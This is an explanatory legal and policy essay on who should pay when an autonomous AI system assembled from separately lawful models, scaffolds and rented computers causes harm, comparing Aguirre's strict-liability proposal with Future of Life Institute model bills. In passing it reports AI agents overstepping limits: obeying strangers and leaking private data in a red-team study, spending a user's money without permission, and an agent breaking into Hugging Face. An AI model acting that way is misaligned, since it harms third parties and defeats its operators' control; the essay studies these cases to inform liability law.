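# Strict and joint liability for autonomous general AI systems built from permitted components

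## How permitted parts become an autonomous system, and who could be sued

Under a proposed rule of strict and joint liability, the people who assemble, run or supply an autonomous AI system would have to pay for the harm it does even if they had taken care, and any one of them could have to pay the whole sum. Supporters would exempt AI that remains a tool. They want the rule to cover AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once, which is how the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines the dangerous systems.

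Limits on AI usually apply to single models, so a person can build an autonomous general system from several models that each fall under every limit. Free software can connect them to an email account, a web browser and a rented computer, and the resulting system can work toward a goal unattended across many kinds of task. Every supplier may have obeyed the law. If the system does damage, it is unclear who should pay, and the answer depends partly on what each part contributes.

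### From answering to acting

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns text. If a user asks one how to cancel a hotel booking, it describes the steps but does not cancel the booking. To do that, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model in a loop and gives it memory, tools and the ability to act. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model plus a "harness", its word for a scaffold. The model supplies language and reasoning, while the scaffold determines what information the model receives, which actions it can take, where long-term records are kept, and what happens when a step fails.

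In the hotel case, the scaffold sends the model a block of text containing the goal, a list of available tools (a browser, an email account, a command line) and any earlier notes. The model returns more text, part of which names a tool and an action in a fixed format, such as using the browser to open the hotel's website. The scaffold reads that instruction, opens the site, adds the page's contents to the block of text and sends everything back to the model, which returns the next step. The cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or spending. Planning uses the same process. One call produces a list of steps, later calls take them in turn, and a further call, perhaps to a different company's model, can check the work. The model itself does not change during the task and, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in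 *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, keeps no memory from one step to the next beyond what the scaffold sends back to it.

OpenClaw is a free scaffold of this sort. It connects a model of the user's choice to messaging, stored memory, command execution and a timer that by default prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents on machines rented from the cloud company Fly.io. Four used Kimi K2.5, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and two used Anthropic's proprietary Claude Opus. The agents had email accounts and unrestricted access to the command line. Twenty researchers interacted with them over two weeks, often trying to break them. Some agents obeyed strangers and gave out private information. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, but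 this did not remove the secret. But scheduled tasks often failed to start, humans initiated most of the actions, and installation needed a good deal of help. The study took place in February 2026, and both models and scaffolds have developed since.

### How much the scaffold adds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a plain loop, one split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a full plan before acting. On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher under its best scaffold than under its worst. This excludes runs spoiled by a software defect; if those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The plain loop also had a somewhat different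 set of tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Among the Anthropic models on the harder level, the strongest gained the most from a better scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction, made before collecting data, that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

Coding results are mixed on how much the scaffold matters. Zhang and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 45.9% to 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software repairs, when only the scaffold changed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) tested three newer open-weight models on a corrected version of that test, each under three scaffolds. Changing the scaffold shifted scores by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for the weaker Inkling. The two stronger models solved about 96% of the tasks or more with every scaffold, so they had little room to improve.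 One of the scaffolds was very simple, with a single command-line tool.

This suggests that the dangerous ability comes more from the model than from the scaffold's author, since a strong model seems to need very little help on such work. It also means scaffolds would be hard to control, because if a crude one is enough, one will always be available. However, these comparisons are all between scaffolds, and none tests a model without one, which could not open the web pages that tasks like GAIA's require.

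Scaffolds still affect cost. Kimi K3 used half as many tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) per solved task under one scaffold as under another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared published results across several tests and found cases where changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about one hundredth of the cost. These savings matter if the person assembling the system has a limited budget.

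A scaffold can also combine models from different companies, and the combination can outperform each model alone. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one model plan and another carry out the plan. On software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 solved 76.2% of tasks. GPT-5.4 in both roles solved 68.2%, and MiniMax-M2.7 in both roles solved 20.2%. On mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.6 planning for the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B reached 80.6%, about the same as Claude alone (80.2%), at a twelfth of the cost. But Claude planning for GLM-5.1 solved only 32% of the software tasks, although each model solved more than 66% without the other. Finding pairs that work therefore requires testing, but not training a new model.

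### A threshold that looks at one model at a time

Laws aimed at the most capable AI mostly identify models by how much computation was used to train them. *California SB 53* (2025), a disclosure law, requires developers of such models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other changes to the same model, but not other models that may one day work alongside it. A scaffold adds nothing to the count because it involves no training.

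An invented case shows the gap.

- Company A releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Training took 6×10^25 operations.
- Volunteer B publishes a free scaffold.
- Company C sells access to a planning model that stays on its own machines. Training took 5×10^25 operations.
- D rents out computers.
- E joins the parts, runs the system, and has 50,000 dollars to their name. The system causes 2 billion dollars of damage.

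Neither A nor C has ever trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so neither is a frontier developer under SB 53. Their two models together exceed that threshold, at 1.1×10^26, but the sum has little technical meaning because two cooperating models are not equivalent to one model trained with their combined computation. Still, the threshold applies to the training of each model and not to the assembled system, which is what acts. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes more than a billion dollars of property damage from a single incident, but only if the incident involves a frontier model, so E's system could cause twice that damage and remain outside the act.

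California's legislators anticipated part of this problem. They found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. But this finding concerns only individual models. According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of less general agents with complementary skills, in which case a search for one very capable model would miss it.

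Jiang and colleagues priced a rented H100, a chip widely used for AI, at 1.87 dollars an hour, and ran the Qwen model on four of them. At that rate, E's budget of 50,000 dollars would rent four chips for about nine months. A's model would presumably be larger and need more chips.

### The law that decides who pays

In February 2025 an OpenAI agent called Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) lists the incident among early harms from AI agents. The reporter knew which company to complain to, but E's victims have five possible defendants. In the usual terms, A, B, C and D are component suppliers. E is the only assembler, meaning the party that joins components into a working system, and also the deployer, who puts the system to use.

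Knowledge of the risks is also divided among the parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical chain in which developers know their model's weaknesses but not its eventual use, while users know the use but may never hear of the weaknesses. Some risks arise only from the way the parts interact, so there may have been nothing for any one supplier to notice.

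Tort law is the part of civil law that makes one person compensate another for harm without requiring a contract between them. Its main ground is negligence, a form of fault-based liability that applies when someone causes harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent. The victim has to prove the carelessness. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even after taking every reasonable precaution. For example, a tiger's keeper is liable if the animal escapes from a sound cage and mauls a neighbor.

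Joint and several liability applies when more than one party is responsible for the same harm, and it lets the victim collect the whole loss from any of them. If two careless drivers collide and one car is thrown into a pedestrian, the pedestrian can recover the entire hospital bill from either driver. The driver who pays can then sue the other for a share, a claim called contribution. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, and the victim bears the risk that one of them cannot pay. Strict liability is a separate matter from joint liability. A court can hold two careless people jointly liable, and a strictly liable company may owe only its own share.

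A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for someone to be held liable for it, which limits how far back along a chain of events liability can extend. A driver who knocks over a lamp post must pay for the parked car it crushes, but not for a late cake delivery across town caused by the resulting traffic jam.

In E's case, the choice between several liability and joint and several liability determines how much the victims recover and who pays. Suppose a court assigns 80% of the responsibility to E and 10% each to A and C. Under several liability, A and C pay $200 million each, E pays $50,000, and the victims are left about $1.6 billion short. Under joint and several liability, the victims can demand the full $2 billion from A. A can then recover $200 million from C by contribution and almost nothing from E, so it bears about $1.8 billion, nine times its own share. Some courts would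 divide E's unpaid share between A and C, so each would pay about $1 billion.

None of this helps the victims unless A or C is liable. US law makes sellers of defective products strictly liable for the injuries the defects cause, but Haykel notes that American courts have typically treated standalone software as a service rather than a product, though that may be starting to change. For now, victims suing the makers of software components would usually have to prove fault.

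E's case therefore raises four questions. Is E alone liable, or are the people who supplied the models, the scaffold and the machines liable too? Must the victims prove that A or B knew what E was building, or that they should have guessed, or need they prove nothing about knowledge? What exemption, if any, is there for a volunteer who gave software away, or for a company whose product was safe until somebody connected it to something else? Does the prospect of paying damages change anyone's conduct when E is judgment-proof (unable to pay what a court would award) and the suppliers may never have heard of E?

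## The proposal for strict and joint liability with exemptions for tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that victims of an autonomous, general and highly capable AI system be able to recover their full loss from anyone who created or operated it, however careful that person had been. He also proposes three other measures: a standard way to count the computation used in AI, hard caps on that computation, and licensing by level of risk. He does not think liability can replace regulation. But regulation is slow (the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force), and he argues that a legislature could immediately settle who is liable, before detailed safety standards exist.

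### Three properties and a default rule

AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, but Aguirre reads its letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strongly autonomous if it carries out multi-step tasks, or takes complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It is strongly general if it handles many kinds of task, including ones its developers never trained it for. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold is expert at predicting the shapes of proteins but does nothing else. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is his example of generality without the other two.

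Aguirre compares an AI tool to a chainsaw and a system with all three properties to a pet tiger. A chainsaw can badly hurt people, but it doesn't act on its own. Developers cannot reliably predict what a general system will do, because they train it instead of writing out its instructions. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable one dependably obedient.

He objects to ordinary fault rules on practical grounds. An AI system cannot be held responsible for what it does, so some person or company must be. Fault would be hard to prove because many parties contribute to a system that none of them fully understands. Lawsuits also take years and tend to end in sums too small to matter much to large companies. Under his rule, the victims of E's system would not have to work out whether A's model, C's planner or B's scaffold went wrong. The developers would have to show that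 the system was safe enough to be exempt. He hopes that companies facing this liability will not build such systems until they can make them controllable, and will build tools instead. He thinks tools can deliver nearly everything people want from AI.

Two further provisions do not depend on a company's willingness to pay. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence (carelessness far beyond the ordinary) or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. This provision still requires fault, so somebody would have to prove what the executives knew or ignored. Judges could also order a halt to training or running a system that endangers the public. Such an order would work even against E, who has almost nothing to lose in damages, if somebody noticed the system in time.

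### The exemptions

A system that qualifies for any one of five exemptions, which Aguirre calls safe harbors, falls back under ordinary liability law, which in the US is mostly based on fault. The table shows how the exemptions apply to the case of A to E, assuming that A's model performs at expert level across many fields.

| Exemption | Condition | A's model alone | E's assembled system |
|---|---|---|---|
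| Low compute | Training and running stay under a ceiling at least ten times below the caps | Yes, at 6×10^25 operations | Depends on whether C's training counts too |
| Weak | Below human expert level at its intended tasks | No | No |
| Narrow | Fixed and quite limited range of tasks | No | No |
| Passive | Very limited ability to act without direct human control, even after modest modification | Doubtful | No |
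| Guaranteed safe | Provably safe, or negligible expected harm | Only with strong evidence | No |

The caps are 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running, so the low-compute ceiling is at most 10^26 and 10^19. E would never reach the running limit. By Aguirre's rough figures, an H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, so reaching the ceiling would take some 10,000 of them. To claim this exemption, a developer only has to supply credible estimates. For the others, the developer must write a safety case, a documented argument that the system meets the condition, and an agency or accredited auditor must approve it. Whether anyone could administer such tests is a large, separate question.

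Because one exemption is enough, a system with all three dangerous properties escapes strict liability if it was trained with little enough computation. Aguirre treats computation as a rough measure of capability and acknowledges that the relation changes over time. He cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models improved at that pace, in about two and a half years a model trained at the exemption's ceiling would match a model trained today at the cap, which is ten times higher. Authorities could lower the caps in response, which would also lower the ceiling.

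Aguirre's proposal would exempt tool AI from strict liability, whereas *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes assigning liability by how people and AI agents interact, would apply strict or product liability when the AI is purely a tool. When a person and an AI share control over a longer stretch of work, it would have courts examine the interaction. The two proposals conflict less than they appear to, because Aguirre's exemptions would leave existing product liability in place wherever courts accept that software is a product.

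### When somebody joins the parts

Aguirre expected people to combine components, so his "passive" exemption covers only models that stay passive "even under modest modification". His definition of strong autonomy likewise includes systems that "can easily be made to perform" long tasks. A's model would probably not qualify as passive and would probably count as strongly autonomous, since strong models seem to need only a crude scaffold to do such tasks. A could correctly object that a scaffold doesn't modify the model itself, so the exemption would be safer if it used the broader "can easily be made to" wording.

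Suppliers of almost any general and highly capable model may fail to qualify for the exemption. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to create such a model that nobody can easily turn autonomous, and suggests models with deliberately weak planning, or pure "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. He lists GPT-4 as lacking autonomy, though he also mentions AutoGPT, an early scaffold built around it. Presumably, then, a model that performs poorly as an agent when someone connects it to a scaffold doesn't count as autonomous.

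For computation, he does offer a method that counts across models. His appendix on counting starts from a single output and traces back every computation that could have changed it, including the training of every network involved. The trace stops where a human has significantly changed the input. In the running case, C's planner writes a plan and A's model carries it out, so the total for each action is their combined 1.1×10^26, just over the ceiling. If E rewrote the plan by hand before passing it on, the trace would stop there and the total would fall to 6×10^25. If A had trained its model on the outputs of C's, C's training would count toward A's model, which would be over the ceiling before E did anything.

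However, Aguirre applies that total to the caps and does not say that it governs the exemption. The caps limit all the computation behind an output. The exemption is for "models" below the ceiling, and a developer claims it by reporting training computation, which Aguirre defines for one network at a time. On that wording, A and C both keep their exemption, and the victims must prove that one of them was careless or settle for E's $50,000. But Aguirre imposes strict liability on creating and operating a "system", and if the exemption also applies to the system, A and C lose it because of something E did without telling them. The victims could then collect the full $2 billion from either. The first reading reopens the gap that the method of counting seems designed to close. The second makes a supplier's liability depend on what strangers do with its component, and no supplier can report the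 training computation behind a combination it has never seen.

Who counts as a creator or operator is also uncertain. In *How to not build AGI*, the web edition of the essay's policy chapter, Aguirre's note on the words "creation and operation" in the liability provision limits the rule to those who create, provide or host the models and excludes end users. Someone who subscribes to a finished agent is plainly an end user. E trained no model, but it hosts A's and put the system together, so it is probably covered. B provides no model, and D hosts one only in the sense that a landlord hosts a tenant's business. Elsewhere Aguirre extends joint liability to all the parties responsible for a product, but he doesn't say how to decide who is responsible. Keep the Future Human's *We must not build AI to replace humans*, the project's short summary, mentions only developers.

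Aguirre recommends building powerful systems from separate parts, none of them close to AGI, that people can monitor and understand. He says humans should make the key decisions, and any part that acts alone needs a guarantee, meaning an estimated probability of failure and a reason to believe the estimate. E could build two very different systems from the same parts, one that needs human approval before every payment and command and one that needs none. This is a good argument for attaching the exemption to the system, because testing A's model alone would give the same result for both. But E would then have to write the safety case, and an amateur with $50,000 is unlikely to get one approved.

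### Dynamite, reservoirs and tigers

Aguirre would have legislators declare the creation and operation of these systems "abnormally dangerous", an existing category in tort law. The category goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided by the House of Lords in 1868. A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, the water broke through old shafts into a neighbor's mine, and the mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. Many American courts at first resisted the rule as a burden on industry, but it survived. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, sets out its modern form, which makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity strictly liable for the resulting harm.

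Courts weigh together six factors from the *Restatement*: the degree of risk, how great the harm is likely to be, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger. E's system most clearly meets the factor about reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability on this ground, because making AI safe is an unsolved technical problem and a developer can follow every best practice and still release something dangerous. The possible harm is also great. The degree of risk is disputed, because the best-documented failures of agents are small and the catastrophes are forecasts. Location hardly matters for software.

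How common the activity is depends on how a court describes it. Anyone can install a free scaffold, so "running an AI agent" may soon be as ordinary as driving, which American courts judge under negligence rather than strict liability. "Running an expert-level system that nobody can control" is rarer. Aguirre has a strong reply to those who cite the value of AI. If tools can provide nearly all of its benefits, a court should count only the extra benefit of the uncontrolled version, which may be small.

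The existing doctrine is narrower than Aguirre's rule in ways that matter to E's victims. It covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. A company that trucks dynamite is strictly liable if the load explodes, but not if the truck hits a pedestrian. It is unclear what the equivalent of the explosion is for AI. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that AI suits strict liability because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) contrasts AI with dynamite, whose harms stay within predictable limits. Unpredictability therefore helps to show that AI is dangerous but makes it harder to say which harms the danger includes. Aguirre avoids this problem by covering "any harms", which would include lost profits, normally outside the doctrine, and perhaps trivial losses such as an unwanted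 order of eggs.

The doctrine also bears more heavily on E than on A. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical maker strictly liable when its product leaked from a rail car, reasoning that activities, not substances, are abnormally dangerous. By analogy, E runs the dangerous activity and A only made something that E used. If a court treated the release of A's model as abnormally dangerous, E's carelessness would not be a defense for A. According to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016), strict liability applies even when a third party's negligent or reckless conduct causes the harm. The *Restatement* takes no position on intentional acts, so A's liability would be an open question if E had meant to do damage.

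Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that courts could extend the category to AI on their own, or state legislatures could instruct them to. Aguirre's preference for legislation seems right because so many of the factors are arguable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers strict liability offenses in UK criminal law, comparing agents that escape their developers' control with chemicals that leak into rivers. Aguirre would reserve criminal penalties for serious fault.

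### The broader proposal of 2023

Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, but he wrote the essay in his own name. The institute had already proposed strict and joint liability in November 2023, in response to a draft EU directive that kept fault as the basis of liability and only made it easier to prove. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) would make developers and deployers of general-purpose AI, both upstream and downstream, jointly liable for the full damage regardless of fault.

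Fernandez gave reasons for strict liability that Aguirre's essay mostly takes for granted. Victims cannot explain how a model produced a harmful output, and even experts struggle to. Judges have no accepted standard of care to apply. A fault rule affects only how carefully a company works, while strict liability also gives it a reason to do less of a dangerous activity. All five large providers whose terms Fernandez examined offered their models "as is", and four limited their liability to $200 or less, or to what the customer had paid. These terms would have left the risk with small firms building on the models, so Fernandez wanted to ban such clauses. Under Fernandez's proposal, each party's share of responsibility would depend partly on what it knew about the potential harm, and the developer's own published documentation would serve as evidence.

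The two plans differ most in scope. The 2023 plan applied to general-purpose systems trained with more than 10^23 operations, whether or not a human supervised them. It covered open-source releases, with at most a narrow exception for academic research. A's model used 600 times that amount and C's 500 times, so both companies would be strictly liable without anyone combining their training totals. Aguirre requires autonomy and expert ability as well as generality, and exempts models trained with a thousand times as many operations. This leaves most of the industry outside strict liability, but it also creates the problem of systems assembled from permitted components. Aguirre is also more lenient toward narrow high-risk systems, which he leaves to ordinary law, whereas Fernandez would have made their providers prove that they had taken care.

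The EU later withdrew the directive before it became law, so the 2023 plan to amend it was never carried out. The Future of Life Institute (2026) now promotes a narrower model bill that makes only frontier developers liable.

### Objections from people who share the concern

Some of the sharpest criticism of the proposal comes from people in the AI safety community who also fear catastrophe. They think it is unfair to make a developer pay after it has done everything possible to prevent harm, since no developer can yet guarantee how its model will behave when others use it. They doubt the analogies to dynamite and tigers, whose dangers are familiar and undisputed, because experts still disagree about the dangers of AI. They also see little practical gain, since courts have handled technical disputes before, including one over the safety of a chainsaw, and a demanding duty of care could make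 companies just as cautious. They propose fault-based liability instead, with the burden of proof reversed so that the developer must show it was careful.

Defenders reply that if the developer doesn't bear the loss, the victim does. They add that for small and moderate harms, the alternative to strict liability is, in practice, no liability.

The critics also say they know of no company that gave up a profitable activity because it feared strict liability. Nuclear power weakens this argument, because Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957 largely because private firms would not take on the full risk of an accident. The critics put the chance of enacting strict liability below 15% and recommended fault rules as more achievable, but the directive that the EU withdrew was based on fault.

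Another reply is that joint and several liability along the whole chain, from the company that trains the model to the person who uses it, would answer many of the objections under either standard. Victims would not need to find the one guilty party, and companies would have a motive to help write clear rules about what each of them must do. This works well when fault is hard to trace among many contributors, but it does less for E's victims, because joint liability only binds parties who are already liable. If the burden of proof is reversed and A shows that it tested its model thoroughly, A owes nothing and the victims can recover only E's $50,000. Under strict liability, A could owe the full $2 billion despite the same testing. The critics consider that unfair to A, while Aguirre sees it as the reason A would think twice before releasing the model.

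## The case for making the frontier developer pay and exempting assemblers

E's victims have lost $2 billion and E has $50,000. Aguirre would make everyone who created or operated the system liable. A narrower plan would put strict liability only on the few companies that train the strongest models, and leave assemblers, scaffold authors and firms that rent out computers under ordinary law. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills focused on these companies for US states to adopt, one covering only catastrophes and the other covering defective models.

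The main argument for the plan is that developers control the risk. According to the findings that open the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, only they have real access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. An assembler can choose what the system may access but cannot see the developer's internal tests. The argument is strongest for failures that begin inside the model, such as a tendency to deceive its user. It is weaker when an assembler gives the system a bank password and turns off the approval step, because the assembler could then have prevented the loss most easily.

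In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not realize for nearly a week that it was responsible. The agent took little of value, only the answers to a hacking test. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites such incidents to argue that the doctrine that governs dynamite should also govern advanced AI. The breach fits the argument for developer liability well, but OpenAI had both built and run the agent, so there was no separate assembler to blame, whereas E's case has one.

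Developers are also more likely than anyone else in the chain to have money. Yet their contracts often pass losses on to smaller firms, as the institute complained in 2023 and again in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Both bills would void any contract clause that makes someone else cover a frontier developer's liability under them. A small group of defendants would know in advance that they must pay, and could set prices or buy insurance accordingly, much as nuclear plant operators do in many countries.

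### Why Weil wants liability without fault

Weil thinks that a demanding standard of care would not be enough, because courts consider too few of a defendant's choices in negligence cases. If the driver of a large SUV hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining the tests a company ran but not its decision to build and release a system it poorly understood.

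Weil gives the example of a company that does all the standard testing before it releases a model. Somebody then gets around the safeguards and runs a massive internet scam. Weil thinks the company would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This is debatable, since a jury might well find it careless to rely on safeguards that the company knew were weak. His view is more convincing if the engineers had no such warning.

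Under strict liability, the company would have to count the possible harm as a cost of releasing the model. Weil does not think this would hold back useful AI. If the benefits exceed the risks, developers and their customers (through higher prices) should be willing to pay for the harm and continue at about the same pace. This works for C, which sells access to its planner, but less well for A, which gives its model away. A has no price to raise, so it could face the full cost of accidents while strangers enjoy most of the benefits.

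Weil also considers gun makers, whom Congress has protected since 2005 from most suits over crimes committed with their products. He thinks AI developers differ because they can build in safeguards against misuse, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder. But users of an open-weight model can often remove its safeguards by further training, so A is closer than C to the gun maker's position.

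In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil argues that liability is well suited to AI because its harms will probably be traceable, though imperfectly, to particular systems and to the people who developed and deployed them. Harm would be easy enough to trace to E's system, but it might not be easy to tell whether A's model or C's was responsible.

Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for legal changes to hold AI companies responsible for both their systems' conduct and catastrophic risks. His earlier essay proposed strict liability for the systems' conduct. For catastrophic risks, it proposed punitive damages after a near miss, because no company could pay for the worst outcomes.

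### A strict rule for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to weigh the six factors from the *Restatement*. A frontier developer would be liable for catastrophic harm however careful it had been, and could not plead that the model had acted on its own. Any one of four kinds of harm would qualify:

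- 100 or more deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure or of something equally vital to the state;
- more than $1 billion of damage to property within twelve months.

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so a hundred separate fatal accidents in a year would be enough. The bill would give nothing to victims who lose $900 million of property, or to Hugging Face on the facts of its breach. Purely financial losses, such as drained bank accounts, may not count as property damage. For the running case, I assume that all $2 billion of the damage is to property.

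This bill defines a frontier developer as one that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and can cause a catastrophe.

Different models can meet the two conditions. A laboratory that had trained one model above the threshold would also be strictly liable for a smaller model that was capable enough. The bill therefore misses only companies that have never done a very large training run, such as A and C.

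The frontier developers in the "chain of development" are jointly and severally liable. These companies helped give the model its abilities, or put it into the form in which it did harm, by designing, training, modifying or releasing it or a predecessor. The chain includes the developer of a base model from which another company distilled its own, usually by training it on the base model's outputs.

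Suppose A had distilled its model from one made by a large laboratory, F. The victims could then sue F for the whole $2 billion, while A, which made and released the model that did the damage, would owe nothing under the bill. This might be true even if A had used F's outputs without permission, though F could argue that its contribution was too remote.

For five years after releasing an open-weight model, the developer is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or anything derived from it, including copies the developer can no longer monitor, correct or withdraw. The general rule for other models does not require the harm to be foreseeable, and its only time limit is that victims must sue within six years of discovering the injury. Victims of a disaster in the sixth year after an open-weight release could argue that the general rule still covers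 the model, and the bill does not clearly rule this out.

Only frontier developers are liable under the act. The exempt groups include deployers, cloud providers, end users, universities, suppliers of tools and software libraries, and integrators who "wrap, orchestrate" or otherwise build a capable model into an agent. A company loses the exemption if the model's developer has day-to-day control of it, so a laboratory could not avoid liability by having a subsidiary run its agents. But an outsider who removes a model's safeguards stays exempt.

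### A companion bill for defective models

The Frontier AI Product Liability Act would make frontier models products under state law, ending the doubt about whether software counts as a product. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer. The Act sets no minimum level of harm, but victims would have to show that the model was defective.

The court would consider whether a person could realistically understand, direct and stop the model in time to prevent the harm, along with the developer's testing, safeguards against misuse and warnings to customers. Developers would have to keep records for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. This makes a defect easier to prove, but a developer with thorough records and good tests might still win, whereas it would lose under the catastrophic harm bill.

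If the model is defective, every frontier developer, distributor and deployer in its "value chain" whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm is jointly and severally liable. A deployer is anyone who uses, operates, integrates or makes available a frontier model, even for their own purposes. The bill therefore protects assemblers much less than its companion does. The institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), incorrectly states that only frontier developers are liable, but then lists distributors and deployers among those who can be jointly liable, as the bill does.

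### The running case under each bill

The table applies both bills to the five parties, on the assumption that A's and C's models are each capable of doing serious harm.

| Party | Catastrophic harm bill | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| A, open-weight model | Not liable: trained with 6×10^25 operations | Liable if its model is defective |
| B, free scaffold | Exempt | Probably outside, as a volunteer supplying no model |
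| C, planning model | Not liable: trained with 5×10^25 operations | Liable if its model is defective |
| D, rented computers | Exempt | Doubtful: distributors include those who host a model in the course of business |
| E, assembler | Exempt | Liable if a model in the system is defective |

For A and C, the main difference is that the catastrophic harm bill requires both a large training run and a frontier model, while the product bill requires either one. The product bill also has a lower bar for capability. A model qualifies if it could cause a death, a serious injury, severe psychological harm or a major disruption of infrastructure while running without meaningful human control. A therefore could not escape the product bill by arguing that its model does nothing until somebody connects it to a scaffold.

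The "or" may also make E a developer as well as a deployer, because E runs a copy of A's model and so arguably "controls" a frontier model. The same would apply to anyone else who runs a capable open-weight model at home. The institute says it is targeting a small number of companies such as OpenAI and Meta, so the wording probably covers more people than the institute intended.

Even so, the victims could find it hard to collect from both A and C. Each model has its own value chain, and C did nothing to A's model except send it plans. If the court finds only A's model defective, A and E are liable, C owes nothing under the bill, and A would pay almost the whole $2 billion. If the court finds neither model defective, because each behaved reasonably and the harm came from the way E joined them, nobody is liable under either bill. E's failure to require human approval would matter only if the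 court saw it as a defect in a model, and A could argue that approval steps are normally part of the scaffold.

A might instead argue that E had substantially altered the model, which would make E the manufacturer. But A would have to prove that the change was unforeseeable and was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning and prompting do not count as substantial alteration, and neither do changes that A should have known the release would make possible. Connecting a model to a scaffold is so common that A would struggle to prove it was unforeseeable.

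State legislators could close part of the gap by lowering the 10^26 threshold, which appears in brackets in both bills so that each state can set its own figure. If the threshold in the catastrophic harm bill were 4×10^25, both A and C would be frontier developers, and the victims could seek the full sum from A without proving a defect. They could do the same with C if its planner also counted as a cause of the harm. But a lower threshold would also cover more small companies, and the case for making developers pay rests partly on their having the money.

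### Proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals in the autumn of 2026 also focused on developers. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue them. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a way for injured people to seek damages from developers. This aim is more modest than the institute's, since a law can make suits easier without removing the need to prove fault.

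The SAFE AI Act would go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's server while doing a harmless task. It fits less well if E wanted the damage, because the model would then have done what its user intended. The act would also help E's victims only if its definition of a developer included A or C. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

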